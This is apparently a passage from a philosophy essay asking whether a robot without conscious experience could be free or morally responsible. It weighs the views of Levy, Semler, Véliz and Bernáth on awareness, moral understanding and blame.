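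People may also picture a machine following a script, even when told that an unconscious robot acts exactly like a person. Nahmias and colleagues suggest something like this to explain why it made no difference whether the robots could learn. Even if everyone agreed about Sal, that would not show that he lacked control over taking the wallet or failed to understand that stealing is wrong.

### Awareness of what makes an act wrong

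The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance. By this standard, a woman who serves a guest walnut cake, unaware that he is allergic to walnuts, is not to blame for making him ill, even though she knows she is serving him the cake.

Levy uses "consciousness" to mean awareness of facts, not experience. He argues that when people are aware of a fact, they can consider it together with everything else they believe and value, so what they do about it expresses who they are. Facts can also influence people without their awareness, but in narrower and more rigid ways. Levy thinks awareness is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. He thinks nobody is responsible for anything, because luck plays too large a part in what people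 do.

Mudrik and colleagues give two reasons why awareness could matter for free will. One is control, since a person who is aware of her decision can reconsider it. The other is *reasons-responsiveness*, the ability to recognise considerations for and against an action and act accordingly. Both come in degrees, and they suggest that freedom does too. A defendant's race may lead a judge to give a harsher sentence without his noticing, even though he also takes into account how dangerous the defendant is. The bias makes his decision less free, but not completely unfree. If he learns about the bias, he can take steps against it, so research on unconscious influences may make people freer.

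They also describe results that would show a choice to be unfree. Suppose shoppers kept taking the snack bar in the middle of the display after learning that position affects choice, even when they had a good reason to take another. They would then not be responding to reasons. None of the studies in the review found this.

On this account, awareness matters because of what it enables people to do, so a system without experience could be free if it had the same control and responded to reasons as well as people do. It would probably still need awareness in Block's sense, because a system can't respond to a wide range of reasons unless information about them is widely available to it. Mudrik and colleagues say that having experiences at all is "arguably" a precondition for freedom, but they do not argue for this.

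Some philosophers think that even awareness is not always necessary for responsibility. Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who in Mark Twain's novel helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn him in. She thinks Huck deserves credit because he acts out of concern for Jim, even though he consciously rejects the values behind what he does. Philosophers with similar views also discuss negligence, such as when a man forgets that he promised to help a friend move house. He may deserve blame because forgetting shows how little he cares.

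Levy's thesis can accommodate Huck's case. Huck knows that Jim will lose his freedom if Huck turns him in, so he is aware of the fact that makes helping Jim right, though he doesn't believe that it makes it right. The forgetful friend is a harder case, because on the day of the move he isn't aware of his promise. A defender of Levy could blame him for something earlier, such as not writing the date down when he knew he might forget. But if he had no idea that he might forget, then either he is not to blame or people are sometimes responsible for things they are unaware of.

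These cases don't show that Voyager could be responsible for taking the rails, because Huck and the forgetful friend are both conscious people. Nahmias and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether philosophers who use such cases would say the same about a creature with no conscious experience.

### A moral agent without experience

Semler (2025) defends this further claim in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. She imagines philosophers helping engineers build a robot that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. The engineers can give it any ability except experience. Semler accepts that the robot must have awareness, and she argues that it could have the four capacities she considers the strongest candidates for requiring experience.

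The robot must first be able to act, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that it could have them. She relies on widely held theories that define these states by what they represent or do, though Searle's followers would dispute those theories.

The robot also needs moral concepts and related ones, such as pain. People can think about someone else's pain without feeling any themselves. The robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain affects how they behave, and that it is wrong to cause it. It would not know how pain feels, but Semler thinks nobody grasps every aspect of a concept.

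Responding to moral reasons involves several steps, all of which a robot could carry out without feeling anything. In Semler's example, Aleks can go home by a short path, on which he would injure a bystander, or by a longer one. He has to notice the danger to the bystander, treat it as a reason against the short path, and choose his route accordingly, so that he would have taken the short path if it had been clear.

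Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they do not feel. In her view, acting for moral reasons requires valuing something, which in turn requires feeling. She says an algorithm's values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with numerical weights.

Semler replies that an agent could want other people to be well off without getting any pleasure from it. She adds that if we learned that a person had made a series of careful moral decisions without being influenced by any feelings, we would hardly conclude that the person had not been responding to reasons.

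This seems a good answer to Véliz's point about valuing. As the discussion of rewards showed, a robot can rank outcomes even if nothing is good or bad for the robot. It could rank a stranger's safety above its own convenience. An injury would be bad because it harmed the stranger, regardless of how the robot felt about it.

### Can something that has never felt pain understand cruelty?

Semler's argument is weakest on moral understanding. An agent that followed a moral rulebook might respond to the right reasons without understanding why they matter. Semler draws on the philosopher Alison Hills, who holds that someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, explain it in her own words and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. Semler argues that these are reasoning abilities and do not require experience.

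Himma held that understanding reasons requires consciousness. Véliz argues more specifically that to understand what it means to inflict pain, an agent must know from experience what pain is. It need not have felt every kind of pain, but it must have some sense of pleasure and pain. Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, briefly make a similar suggestion that people need experience to grasp why others' pleasure and pain matter morally, though Levy's own thesis about responsibility required only awareness.

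Semler answers that people understand the moral importance of many experiences they have never had. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one. A woman who has felt only ordinary sadness can't claim on that basis to understand depression. People also know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like. Semler concludes that this understanding doesn't come from their own experience.

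But everyone in these examples has felt something bad. They may understand why the octopus's suffering matters by thinking that it is bad for the octopus in something like the way pain is bad for them. Someone who has never seen violet can understand that it is another colour, but someone blind from birth may not understand colour as well. So Semler's examples show that moral understanding doesn't require any particular experience, but they leave open whether it requires some experience. She concedes that her claim is partly speculative, since nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, but she thinks her opponents still have to explain what having felt pain would add to knowing that pain is bad.

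A robot without consciousness can give at least part of an explanation of why it is wrong to scald people. It can say that scalding hurts, and that pain is bad because people in pain beg for it to stop and call it awful. A person could give the same answers but would also know what pain feels like. The robot is like a music student, deaf from birth, who has learned from critics which performances are moving and can predict what they will say about the next one. He knows a great deal about music but seems to lack what makes people care about it.

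It is less clear that responsibility requires the missing part. If the deaf student sabotaged a concert, he would be to blame, because he knew how much it mattered to the audience. Similarly, a robot that scalded someone might know that its victim would give up almost anything to avoid being scalded, and that this was a reason not to do it. Other wrongs don't seem to depend on pain in this way. A robot that forged votes could understand as well as a person does how this corrupts an election.

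It seems, then, that a robot without experience would understand some wrongs less fully than people do, and it might be less responsible for those. That would not make it incapable of all responsibility. Véliz could reply that elections, too, matter only because of how they ultimately make people feel. She would then need to defend the controversial ethical view that nothing matters except how conscious beings feel.

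### Blaming something that cannot feel guilt

Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, presents two arguments that unconscious machines cannot be morally responsible. One, which is close to Véliz's, is that a care robot could follow the rules of good care without knowing why they are good, whereas people know from experience how much suffering neglect can cause.

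The other argument, which Bernáth takes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, is about blame. Being responsible for a wrong means being someone whom others could in principle appropriately blame for it. Blame is a mild punishment, or at least involves being disposed to punish, and its purpose is to make the wrongdoer feel shame or guilt. An unconscious agent cannot feel shame or guilt, or suffer in any other way, so it cannot be responsible.

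Bernáth supports this with an example. You blame someone, and she replies that she can see why you are angry and that she should have acted differently. She adds that she feels nothing about it but will do better next time. Bernáth thinks you would wonder whether blaming her had any point, since telling her what she did wrong would have been enough.

Your anger may well be wasted on her, but she could still have been responsible. If she knew at the time that she was acting wrongly and could have stopped, she owes you an apology and perhaps compensation. Semler similarly argues that praising an unconscious agent to make it happy would be pointless, but that the agent could still deserve praise.

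Semler accepts that her argument won't persuade people who consider emotions central to responsibility. The two sides partly mean different things by "responsible". An unconscious robot can't be responsible if that means others can appropriately try to make it feel guilty, but perhaps it can be if responsibility means being answerable for how one acted on reasons one understood.

Bernáth's main target is what he calls the Extension Argument, which he finds in the work of Dennett and the legal theorist Jaap Hage:

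1. Highly developed unconscious machines do not differ from people in any way that matters for responsibility.
2. If so, the consequences should determine whether we hold machines and people responsible.
3. It could turn out that holding machines responsible has good consequences overall.
4. If holding a type of being responsible has good consequences overall, beings of that type are responsible.
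5. So it could turn out that unconscious machines are responsible.

Dennett thinks that people take fewer bad risks when they know that others will hold them responsible. Hage adds that an intelligent program could also take its possible responsibility into account when deciding what to do.

Hage supports the first premise by arguing that science has found no effect of experience as such on what people do. Bernáth replies that, by the same standard, science has not found experience at all. Hage could say that people know from their own case that they have experiences, but it also seems obvious to them in the same way that pain makes them pull back a hand they have just hit with a hammer. If Hage instead denied that experience exists, it would be hard to explain what makes any consequences good or bad, and the other premises depend on this.

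Bernáth also objects that nobody knows what the long-term consequences of blaming machines would be. His simplest objection is to the fourth premise. When people want to know who is responsible for a fire, they ask what happened before it started, not whether blaming someone would do any good. This seems right, and it is enough to undermine the argument, because it can be useful to treat something as responsible even if it isn't.

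Bernáth concludes only that the Extension Argument is too weak to show that unconscious machines could be responsible, which leaves open whether they could be. His criticisms also mostly don't apply to Semler's argument. She doesn't claim that experience has no effects, and she thinks it often guides people's moral decisions. She also doesn't base responsibility on the consequences of blame.

Bernáth suggests that defenders of responsible machines would do better to follow Strawson. If people came to blame machines of their own accord, one could argue that this practice was enough to make the machines responsible, whatever their inner workings. But he suspects that people may be unable to blame a machine this way without also regarding it as conscious. The first study by Nahmias and colleagues offers some support for this. Students who thought the robots had conscious experiences rated them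 as more responsible than the other students did, although all of them had read about the same behaviour.
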